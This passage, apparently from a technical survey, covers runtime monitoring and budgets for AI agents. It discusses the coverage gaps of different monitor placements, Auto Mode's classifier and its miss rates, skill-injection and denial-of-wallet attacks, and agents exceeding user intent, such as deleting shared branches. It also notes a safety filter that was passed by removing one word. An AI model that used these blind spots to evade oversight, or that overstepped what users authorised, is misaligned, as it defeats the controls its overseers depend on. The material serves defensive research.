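A runtime monitor, such as a broker, can check only the requests that reach it. Its placement therefore largely determines how close an agent system comes to checking every access, as Anderson's panel required.

### Where a monitor can sit

Monitors for agents usually take one of four forms. A gateway sits on the network between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The harness can check calls itself in its dispatcher, which carries out tool calls. A separate policy engine can run at the same point, inside the agent's own process. A kernel monitor runs in the core of the operating system, where it can observe programs' system calls.

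When the invoice agent requests a payment through a gateway, both the gateway and the harness can read the payee and the amount. The harness also has the session, so it can identify which invoice the agent opened beforehand. A kernel monitor can detect only that some program connected to the payment service's address. But if a script copies the bank-account list to another folder, the kernel monitor can record the copy even though it didn't appear in any tool call.

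*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts the kinds of action covered from each position a monitor can occupy. It lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, including tools that run inside the harness, programs the harness starts, direct network connections, calls to tool servers, work handed to other agents and jobs that run later. The researchers compiled the list from real harnesses, with two language models proposing and reviewing entries, so it may not be complete.

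| Position | What the monitor can read | Routes it checks in every set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | The contents of tool requests sent over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 of 15 |
| Gateway that also carries calls to tool servers on the same machine | The contents of all these requests | 3 of 15 |
| Harness permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 of 15 |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | Argument values, but not the tool name or session | 5 of 15 |
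| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and which program started which, but not contents or the tool involved | 13 of 15 |

The other three of the eight arrangements in the analysis are a harness with no control, a plain gateway with all other outgoing connections blocked, and harness permissions combined with a gateway. Blocking outgoing connections closes a route without anyone having to judge the traffic on it.

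The counts come from analysing the designs and leave out routes whose coverage depends on the set-up. For example, a gateway checks a call from one tool to another only if the first tool sends the call through the gateway.

Five routes are visible only from the kernel. They include background programs that keep running after the tool call has ended and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions doesn't cover these routes; it only provides more information about calls the harness was already checking. However, a kernel monitor cannot observe a tool whose whole effect stays in the harness's memory, and it also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

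Toyoda and colleagues treat file operations that the harness performs itself as a route that harness permissions do not check, and give Claude Code's file tools as an example. This looks doubtful, because Claude Code asks by default before it modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Harness permissions may therefore cover more in some products than their table shows.

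### What the kernel product missed

Toyoda and colleagues then tested all eight arrangements with a fixed set of 15 actions. A script replayed the actions, so no language model was involved and every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared this record with the monitor's log. If a monitor logged an action as refused, they confirmed from the kernel record that the action had left no trace. Before each run, the monitor also had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it was working.

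Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened direct network connections or used credentials. Harness permissions checked only the seven tool calls.

For the kernel position, the researchers used ActPlane, the only kernel-level system they identified that could fill this role. It checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed eight, which were all of the tool calls and one network transmission of a kind it did not yet cover. A kernel monitor acts only where its developers have attached a hook, which is a check on one kind of operation. The 13 routes are therefore the most that a monitor in this position could cover, and a real product can cover far fewer. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

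Harness permissions and ActPlane missed almost entirely different actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining monitors at different layers but did not test this pair together.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the analysis is still untested. "Checked" means only that the action passed through a checkpoint, so a monitor that approved every payment to a fraudster could still have full coverage.

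### Monitors that judge intent

Fixed rules work when a company can list in advance what it allows, but they are less useful when permission depends on what someone meant. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked to delete the shared branches.

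Auto Mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, uses a language model classifier to make this judgement. It lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input because they might persuade it to approve an action it should block. It leaves out tool results because they can contain injected instructions, and a separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

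If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell from its restricted view whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The opposite problem arises when a command matches the request but does more than the user expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that Auto Mode allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first, then giving the approving model a short report of the effects. The report had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and the approver took about as long with the report as without it. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. Tether uses a similar trial run but reaches its verdict with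 fixed rules.

A model can also filter what the agent reads. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests a "guardian" model placed between an agent and its skills. One version filters each skill when the agent opens it, and the other rewrites all the skills beforehand, much like an admission check. The two versions were compared on 43 cases chosen because they were vulnerable to reworded attacks. Without a guardian, at least one wording succeeded in 81.4% of these cases. Rewriting beforehand reduced this to 39.5%, and filtering during the run reduced it to 18.6%.

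The results were less clear on the larger set of 139 cases, which used the original wording. For the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.2% of attacks succeeded with rewriting beforehand, compared with 12.9% with filtering during the run. Rewriting beforehand did worse for the agent based on DeepSeek, and the two methods tied for the third agent. Filtering during the run may help more against unfamiliar wording, but these tests don't show that it is better in general.

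### Auto Mode's error rates

Auto Mode's classifier works in two steps. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and is tuned to block uncertain cases. If the verdict is "block", it evaluates the action again with written reasoning.

Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The quick first step alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But the second step also let through some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

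The 17% is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent for more than it covered. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that Auto Mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came in the user's own message. The classifier's decisions therefore depend on the harness keeping other people's text out of those messages.

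Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares it with people who approve commands by hand. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

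The testers worked in a set-up built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. They may be only slightly more careful, though, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Anthropic also paid two outside firms for tests. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Auto Mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in Auto Mode. Those attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without Auto Mode, so the test provides little evidence of what Auto Mode adds. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation.

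One independent test gave much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested Auto Mode on requests that left the agent's authority unclear, using 128 scenarios about tasks such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. Auto Mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that should have been stopped, according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

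| Test of Auto Mode | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not stated | 7% | Not stated |
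| Independent test with unclear authority | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from the 93 of 253 actions that never reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of these should have been stopped. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did receive, or 70.3%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the test took place in April, before Anthropic's August improvements. A company can't infer its own miss rate from any row of this table, because the rate depends heavily on how clearly its users say what they want.

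### Letting cheap rules choose what a model reviews

A model that reviews every action adds cost and delay. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use rules to select which actions a model reviews. A rule may cover one action or a sequence. For the invoice agent, a rule might select any payment to an account that changed since the last invoice. The model then reads the recent trace and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious before it takes effect. One "malicious" label or three "suspicious" ones flag the run.

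A language model also wrote the rules. Over five rounds, it revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful.

| | Model reviews every action | Model reviews selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| False-positive rate | 11.8% | 5.9% |
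| Reviews per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The selective version used about 70% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, probably partly because each review is another chance to raise one. It missed ten harmful runs that the full review caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action, such as a mouse click recorded without the button's name. In the other five, the model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

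The reviewing model's provider has its own safety filter, which sometimes refused to process a trace with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection, which affects both detection rates. Of the selective version's 59 detections, 14 came only from a refusal. If refusals did not count, its detection rate would be at least 55.6%, but the exact figure is unknown because a refusal ended the review. In one case the filter rejected a trace because the task asked for "silent" screenshots, and accepted it once that word was removed.

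The false-positive rate isn't stable either. It was 24.2% on 74 runs set aside during development and 5.9% in the final test, so a company that adopted the system after seeing only the final test might get more false positives than it expected.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also intervene before the agent attempts a forbidden action. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) distinguishes ordinary monitors, which check the trace so far, from predictive ones, which estimate how likely a violation is in the steps to come.

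Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built both kinds. They write rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of their examples requires that a company eventually pay every valid invoice it receives:

`always (received → eventually paid)`

A language model reads each step and labels it with the facts that hold, such as "received" or "paid". An ordinary program then works out what the rule still requires. If the rule is that every invoice received must eventually be paid, then after an invoice arrives the remaining rule is "eventually paid, and always (received → eventually paid)". Once the company pays, "eventually paid" is removed. The monitor can never report that this rule was violated, because it is one of Schneider's liveness properties. It can report a violation of a rule that forbids payment until the agent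 has matched the invoice to an order.

The researchers divide the work because language models judge such rules poorly on their own. In one test, models had to decide whether one event had occurred and another had followed it, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 steps and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models judged this rule well, but their accuracy fell in a similar way on a more complicated one.

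In logs from simulated tasks, even with a small model only labelling events, the program found violations more reliably than the largest models did without it. However, the reference answers came from the same program using perfect labels, so the comparison could reveal labelling errors but not a mistake in the written rule.

For the predictive version, the monitor generates several possible continuations of the run and estimates the probability of a violation within three steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor can respond in one of these ways:

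- It generates five possible outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It reminds the agent, in ordinary language, of what the rule still requires.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model with instructions to obey the rules and nothing about the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tried these responses in simulations of parcel delivery, cooking and laboratory work, with 40 runs for each method. In every combination of model and simulation, at least one response reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The most effective response varied, so a company would have to test the responses on its own agent.

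The forecast also cannot account for information the agent has yet to receive, because the researchers' method generates every step after the first without new input from outside. It could predict that the invoice agent is about to skip a check, but not what the agent will do after opening a fraudulent invoice that nobody has read yet.

*ProbGuard* (2025) uses a learned model of how the system tends to move between kinds of state to estimate the probability that a run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the monitor stricter, but also makes it stop more runs that would have stayed safe. These mistakes are hard to find afterwards because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

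### Why most alarms are false

Rare harm causes the same problem for live monitors as for SkillDetonate. Suppose a company runs its agents 100,000 times and 10 of the runs are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and has a false-positive rate of 2%, so it flags 9 of the harmful runs and about 2,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 2,009 alarms are real, or about one in 223. If a clerk spends five minutes on each alarm, the company pays for about 167 hours of work to find at most 9 harmful runs, since the clerk may miss some.

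In general, with *N* runs of which *h* are harmful, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

`d × h / (d × h + f × (N − h))`

When harmful runs are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate *f* than on the detection rate *d*. In this example, raising *d* from 90% to 100% adds one real alarm, while cutting *f* from 2% to 0.1% removes about 1,900 false alarms. With *d* still at 90%, that cut leaves 109 alarms, of which 9 are real.

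Test results can hide this because researchers usually include many harmful runs. More than half of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' final test were harmful, so 59 of the selective version's 63 alarms were correct. If only 10 runs in 100,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 800 would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

Auto Mode's 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks is per tool call, not per run. If errors were independent, a run of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower. Gusto, a company that uses Auto Mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block, whether justified or not.

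A second check on the flagged runs can remove many false alarms. If the second check also catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 2% of harmless ones, about 8 real alarms and 40 false ones remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models that read the same trace may well make the same ones.

### What to do after an alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next.

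| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The action goes ahead, but someone can investigate later | Someone may read a useless entry |
| Pause | The action waits | The work waits too |
| Ask a person | The person can refuse the action, if they notice the danger | The person loses time and may pay less attention to the next request |
| Block and continue | The action fails, but the agent may try another way | The agent has to find another way |
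| Terminate | The whole run ends | The work is lost or left half finished |

*AgentTrust* (2026) matches its response to the damage an action could do. An action gets a higher risk level if it can't be undone, reaches beyond the project's own files, or involves passwords or keys. The system allows low-risk actions, warns about medium-risk ones, and blocks the rest. This suits a coding agent better than the invoice agent, because few payments can be undone with certainty, so the same scale would block nearly all of the invoice agent's work.

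Auto Mode blocks an action and tells the agent to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. In scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the request waits until someone opens the session. A request early in an overnight run could therefore delay the rest of the work until morning.

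Zhang and colleagues' system terminates an agent once it is flagged. This limits the damage from an agent that would otherwise keep trying, but at a 2% false-positive rate it would also end about 2,000 harmless runs in the example above.

A stricter setting is worthwhile if the extra harm it prevents would cost more than the extra false alarms. Suppose the company could raise detection from 90% to 95% by accepting a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 2%. Per 100,000 runs, it would catch an average of 0.5 more harmful runs and get about 3,000 more false alarms. If a clerk has to answer each false alarm at a cost of €5, the change costs €15,000 and is worthwhile only if a harmful run would cost the company more than €30,000. If the agent tries again instead, at a cost of 5 cents, the change costs €150 and the threshold falls to €300.

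For an invoice agent that might send €1,900 to a fraudster, the stricter setting is worth using if an automatic retry handles the flagged actions, but not if a clerk does. The calculation overestimates the clerk's reliability, because it assumes that the 3,000th request gets the same attention as the first.

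## 2023 to 2026: budgets for tokens, money and irreversible actions

Enforcing a budget only requires comparing a running total with a cap, without judging whether an action is harmful. This makes budgets an obvious remedy for an agent that fails to stop.

Such agents appeared as soon as language models could choose their own next steps. AutoGPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, gave a model a goal and let it make one call after another. If a step failed, the program could repeat it indefinitely, and the user paid for every attempt. The research workflow that ran up a $47,000 bill had the same problem on a larger scale. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) relays an account in which the workflow looped for eleven days in late 2025 before the invoice arrived.

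### The catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), published in June, catalogues better-documented cases. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". The catalogue has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026, of which 63 are confirmed overruns reported by users. Most of the others are maintainers' admissions that a budget function was missing or broken (28) or users' requests for such a function (14).

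| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or unreliable cost reporting | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget function in the framework | 12 |
| Work handed to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts cover all 110 entries, not only the confirmed overruns. They are rough, because two people who independently sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the causes.

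The largest reported loss, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the Claude Code function that shortens long conversations. Both sums are far below $47,000, but a company with a $47,000 bill has little reason to describe it in a public issue tracker.

Khan selected projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without that filter and found similar reports in 12 of them, although only one person classified the reports. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but only after somebody had paid for the overrun. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun, but a search for overruns would be unlikely to find such cases.

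### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

"Growing context" can make a run expensive even if nothing goes wrong. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so on every turn the harness re-sends the instructions, the earlier messages and the earlier tool results. The provider charges for all of them again. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *T*, then by the formula in Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, *N* turns consume this many input tokens:

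`N × P + N × (N − 1) / 2 × T`

The first part is the original prompt, which the harness sends *N* times. The second part is what each turn adds. The harness re-sends the first turn's addition *N* − 1 times, the second turn's *N* − 2 times, and so on.

The table uses a first prompt of 5,000 tokens, with 2,000 more added each turn. Prices are for Mistral Small 4, a cheap model that costs 15 cents per million input tokens, and output costs extra.

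| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 2.1 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 50 | 2.7 million | 40.5 cents | 5.4 cents |
| 100 | 10.4 million | 156 cents | 18.3 cents |

Even if every turn adds the same amount of text, the second 50 turns use almost three times as many input tokens as the first 50, so a limit on turns is a poor substitute for a limit on money.

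With caching, the provider keeps a processed copy of the prompt and, if the next prompt begins with the same text, charges less for that part. For this model, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The last column assumes that the cache covers everything the harness has sent before. The bill is then much smaller, but it still more than triples when the number of turns doubles.

The actual savings from caching depend on the provider. In 20 test sessions with Mistral, Zhang and colleagues found that the cache covered 58% of the input and halved the bill. In 20 sessions with Groq, it covered 2% of the input and cut the bill by less than 1%. A money budget therefore has to use the price the provider charged for each part of the prompt.

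The harness can also send the model less text. When Zhang and colleagues deleted earlier tool results, agents completed 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the harness replaced the results with short summaries of facts, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On tasks with repetitive tool results, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising it.

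### Reserving money before a call

The simplest way to cap spending is to add up the bill after each call and stop the agent once the total reaches the limit. But the provider reports exact usage only after a call finishes, so the last call can take the total past the cap. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A single call can also be very large, and Khan lists one framework whose component for observing agents sent up to 2 million tokens at once.

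To prevent this, the harness can reserve the money first:

1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer.
2. It adds this estimate to what the agent has already spent and to any other reservations. If the sum exceeds the cap, the harness refuses the call or shortens it.
3. Otherwise, it reserves the estimated amount and makes the call.
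4. When the answer arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

Suppose an agent has spent 90 cents of a $1 budget. Its next prompt costs 6 cents, and the answer could cost up to another 6. A harness that only checks spending after each call would allow this one, because the budget isn't yet spent, and the total could reach $1.02. If the harness instead reserves the maximum cost before each call, it needs 12 cents and has only 10, so it can refuse the call or limit the answer to 4 cents' worth of text.

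Khan tested both methods on a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents. Five common set-ups, which either counted steps or checked the cost after each call, exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's reservation system never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one run would, but the system also stayed within its cap in 160 more varied runs. In another comparison, a limit on the number of steps let spending reach about 14 times the cap.

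Reserving money before each call can make a system refuse tasks it could afford, because a safe estimate is usually much too high. Khan's standard method reserves four to six times what calls cost. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, it served 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4 cents. The average call cost less than a fifth of a cent, but the system reserved about 1 cent for each, and slightly less than that was left. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand makes the estimate nearly exact but adds one to two seconds to each call.

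Even a cautious estimate can be too low for models that reason at length before they answer. Providers charge for this hidden reasoning, and according to Khan, the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it. These models need a separate reasoning limit, set with the provider. The reservation system also relies on the provider's usage reports, which are sometimes incomplete.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

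Sub-agents running at the same time can together exceed a budget even if each one has checked it. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents that each made one call. Each call was estimated at 0.031 cents and actually cost 0.023 cents.

| How the sub-agents share the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks the total, makes its call and then records the cost | 60 | 3 | 69 |
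| Each reserves 31 from the common total before its call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Each receives a third of the budget in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Each receives a third of the budget in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first row, all three sub-agents check the budget before any has recorded a cost, so each finds the full 60 available. Reservations prevent this only if the check and the reservation happen in one step that no other sub-agent can interrupt. Fixed shares are also safe, but in the third row they prevent all work because a share of 20 doesn't cover an estimate of 31.

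Khan's own software uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can stop a program from copying a value or using it twice, so a program in which two sub-agents spend the same share of the budget doesn't compile. A correctly written counter in any language enforces the cap just as well, but with Rust a developer can't forget the precaution.

Ye and Tan define a more general scheme, an agent contract with seven parts, `C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)`. The last column applies it to the invoice agent.

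| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | What the agent receives, and in what form | Invoices, orders and the list of bank accounts |
| *O* | What it must deliver, with a minimum quality | A report with one line per invoice |
| *S* | The skills and tools it may use | Reading the folder, writing the report, requesting payments |
| *R* | A cap on each resource | 3 million tokens, 200 tool calls, $2 in model costs |
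| *T* | The starting time and maximum duration | Two hours from 6 p.m. |
| *Φ* | Weighted conditions for success | All invoices matched or flagged |
| *Ψ* | Events that end the contract in any case | A cap reached, time expired, a clerk cancels |

An agent that splits up its work gives each sub-agent its own contract. Together, the sub-agents may not consume more of any resource than the parent's budget allows, a rule that Ye and Tan call a conservation law. They suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises and dividing the rest in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, the sub-agents would get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. Any unused budget returns to a common pool.

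Ye and Tan report no violation of this law in 50 trials with three agents each, but they enforced it when handing out the shares. The agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 was part of the same experiment, so the shares can add up correctly even when an agent exceeds its own. Only reserving tokens before each call would prevent such overruns.

### One budget for a run across several services

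A budget can also fail if each service keeps its own count. Microsoft found this fault in a test of TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent, which ran as a separate process and wrote a summary. The run had a $2 cap, but each process started its own counter at zero, so the two agents could have spent $4 while every local check passed.

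Common cost controls have a related weakness, because a gateway between the agents and the model provider usually counts spending by access key, team or user rather than by run. If a run uses several keys or providers, no single count includes all its costs. One runaway run may also use up the monthly cap on a shared key and stop every other run that uses it. A limit on each request helps even less, because a loop can make hundreds of cheap requests.

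TokenOps gives every run an identifier and passes it along with the work, including to other services. A single ledger records the cost of every call under that identifier, along with the agent and step that made the call, so a developer can see later where the money went.

Exact counting delays each call because the harness has to query the shared ledger first. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the ledger after the call. That copy may be out of date when several agents work at once, so a company that needs a firm cap has to choose exact counting.

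Most of TokenOps' rules are meant to keep the run going. At about 80% of the budget, the harness switches to a cheaper model, trims the prompt and tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the budget, the harness limits the length of the answer or halts the run. It also halts runs that reach the cap, make too many calls or keep repeating the same step despite a correction, and then refuses further calls until an operator resumes the run. A halt could stop the invoice agent after it makes a payment but before it records that payment in the report, so it makes sense for a company to reserve some of the budget for finishing such steps.

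In 27 trials, Microsoft measured an average cost of 1.4 cents per run with TokenOps and 6.8 cents without it. The share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. An increase is expected from a system that enforces a cap, and it doesn't show whether the answers were still correct. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

For some resources, waiting is better than stopping or switching to something cheaper. *MemMux* (Muku, 2026) budgets the memory that coding agents use on one computer. A new agent waits in a queue if its expected memory use doesn't fit. In a test with twelve agents that together needed more memory than the machine had, only about five ran at a time, and the machine never moved data to its much slower disk. Without the budget, all twelve ran at once, and the machine moved about 2 gigabytes to disk. Muku didn't measure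 which method finished the work sooner.

### Budgets as detectors

Unusual spending can also reveal an attack. In a "denial-of-wallet" attack, the attacker controls an outside tool that the agent has permission to use. The tool returns a plausible result padded with useless text, along with a suggestion to request the next page. The harness keeps the result in the conversation, so the padding adds to the cost of every later call.

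Zhang and colleagues tried such attacks on six model families. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. Their defence checks the prompt's size, its growth, the number of tool calls and the total cost before the harness makes another call.

The growth check raised the alarm first in nearly all the recorded attacks. It compares the current prompt with the previous one and stops the run if this condition holds:

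`Δp > A, or (Δp / p₁ > R and Δp > M)`

Here, *Δp* is the growth in tokens since the last call and *p₁* is the size of the first prompt. The middle of three settings uses 10,000 tokens for *A*, 3 for *R* and 2,000 for *M*. If the invoice agent's first prompt has 5,000 tokens, a tool result that adds 12,000 triggers the alarm because it exceeds *A*. If the first prompt has 500 tokens, a turn that adds more than 2,000 triggers it because that is over four times the first prompt.

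A run that adds exactly 2,000 tokens per turn never triggers the growth check, although it would reach 10.4 million tokens after 100 turns. The cost check covers this case by adding up the price of all input and output so far and stopping the run once the total exceeds a limit, which is 10 cents in the middle setting. It checks the total after each call, so the last call can push the total past the limit. In recorded runs that the researchers designed to evade the growth check or test the other limits, the highest total was 10.5 cents.

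Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, and the defence stopped all of them in each of its three settings. Without the growth check, the defence stopped five of the six types of attack at turn 4 to 6 instead of turn 2 or 3, and the victim paid 4 to 15 times as much. The defence also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

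The growth check raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs, about 0.2%. Both were in runs with very small first prompts. The harmless runs averaged only about three turns, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the check would raise false alarms on long tasks.

### Caps that interrupt honest work

Long tasks did much worse under the other fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and a limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted every one at turn 6. Enforcing that limit only if the retained text was also growing suspiciously removed all 60 interruptions, but the 10-cent cap still stopped 7 workflows before they were finished.

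They therefore tried releasing money in stages. The agent starts with a cap of 10 cents. The cap rises to 13 cents after the agent completes 7 of 10 milestones, and to 16 cents after it completes all 10. The harness verifies the milestones itself, because an agent under attack might claim progress it hasn't made.

| Result for 24 tasks | Fixed cap of 10 cents | Cap that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
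| Completed correctly | 13 | 22 |
| Interrupted by the cap | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

The comparison somewhat favors the rising cap, which allowed up to 16 cents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have completed as many tasks. The fixed cap also did worse when its run came first and the cache was still empty. Tying the budget to progress keeps an attacker's padding from increasing it. But somebody has to define milestones that software can verify, which is easier for matching invoices than for open-ended research.

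A cap may also reduce the quality of an agent's work without visibly interrupting it. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems. With a contract that capped tokens, the agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without a contract. The difference could be due to chance. The contract also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six and told the agents how much budget was left, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from the cap.

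These results suggest basing a cap on the costs of completed long runs rather than the average run. A company could also have the monitor warn the operator well before a run reaches the cap.

### Pricing actions by the loss they could leave

A more basic objection is that harmful actions can be cheap, as the theft from the DAO was. At Mistral's prices, the invoice agent could read 10,000 tokens and write a 2,000-token message containing suppliers' bank details for about a quarter of a cent, which is within any useful cap.

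*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes budgeting actions by the damage they could leave behind instead of the resources they consume. Each action is charged for the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other remedies. Because nobody knows this loss in advance, the system uses a cautious estimate, such as an amount the loss should stay below in 95% of cases. A signed long-term contract therefore uses much more of the budget than a draft order the company can cancel.

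The charge counts against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. Before the action, the system reserves the charge in all three and refuses the action if any budget would go over its limit. If the action is cancelled, the system returns the charge to all three. Each budget refills after a set period, such as a day.

An agent that could decide how much each action counts against its budget could get around the limit by describing a nonrefundable payment as refundable. Software outside the agent therefore identifies each action from the tool the agent calls and the request it sends, then looks up the amount to deduct in a list the agent can't change. If the software can't identify an action, it deducts the largest amount listed for any class the action might belong to.

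The company with the invoice agent could use a list like this, with a budget of €5,000 a day:

| Action | Charge |
|---|---|
| Pay an account that the supplier has used for over a year | 5% of the amount |
| Pay an account that is new or has changed recently | 100% of the amount |
| Send a payment request of an unknown kind | 100% of the amount |
| Write a line in the report | Nothing |

A payment of €1,900 to a long-standing account counts as €95 against the daily budget, so the agent can make 52 of them in a day. If it tries to send 500 such payments to a fraudster's new account, the system allows two and refuses the rest. The company loses €3,800 instead of €950,000, though it may not notice until someone checks the payments. An ordinary €5,000 cap on the day's total payments would limit the loss equally well, but it would also stop the agent after two legitimate payments of that size.

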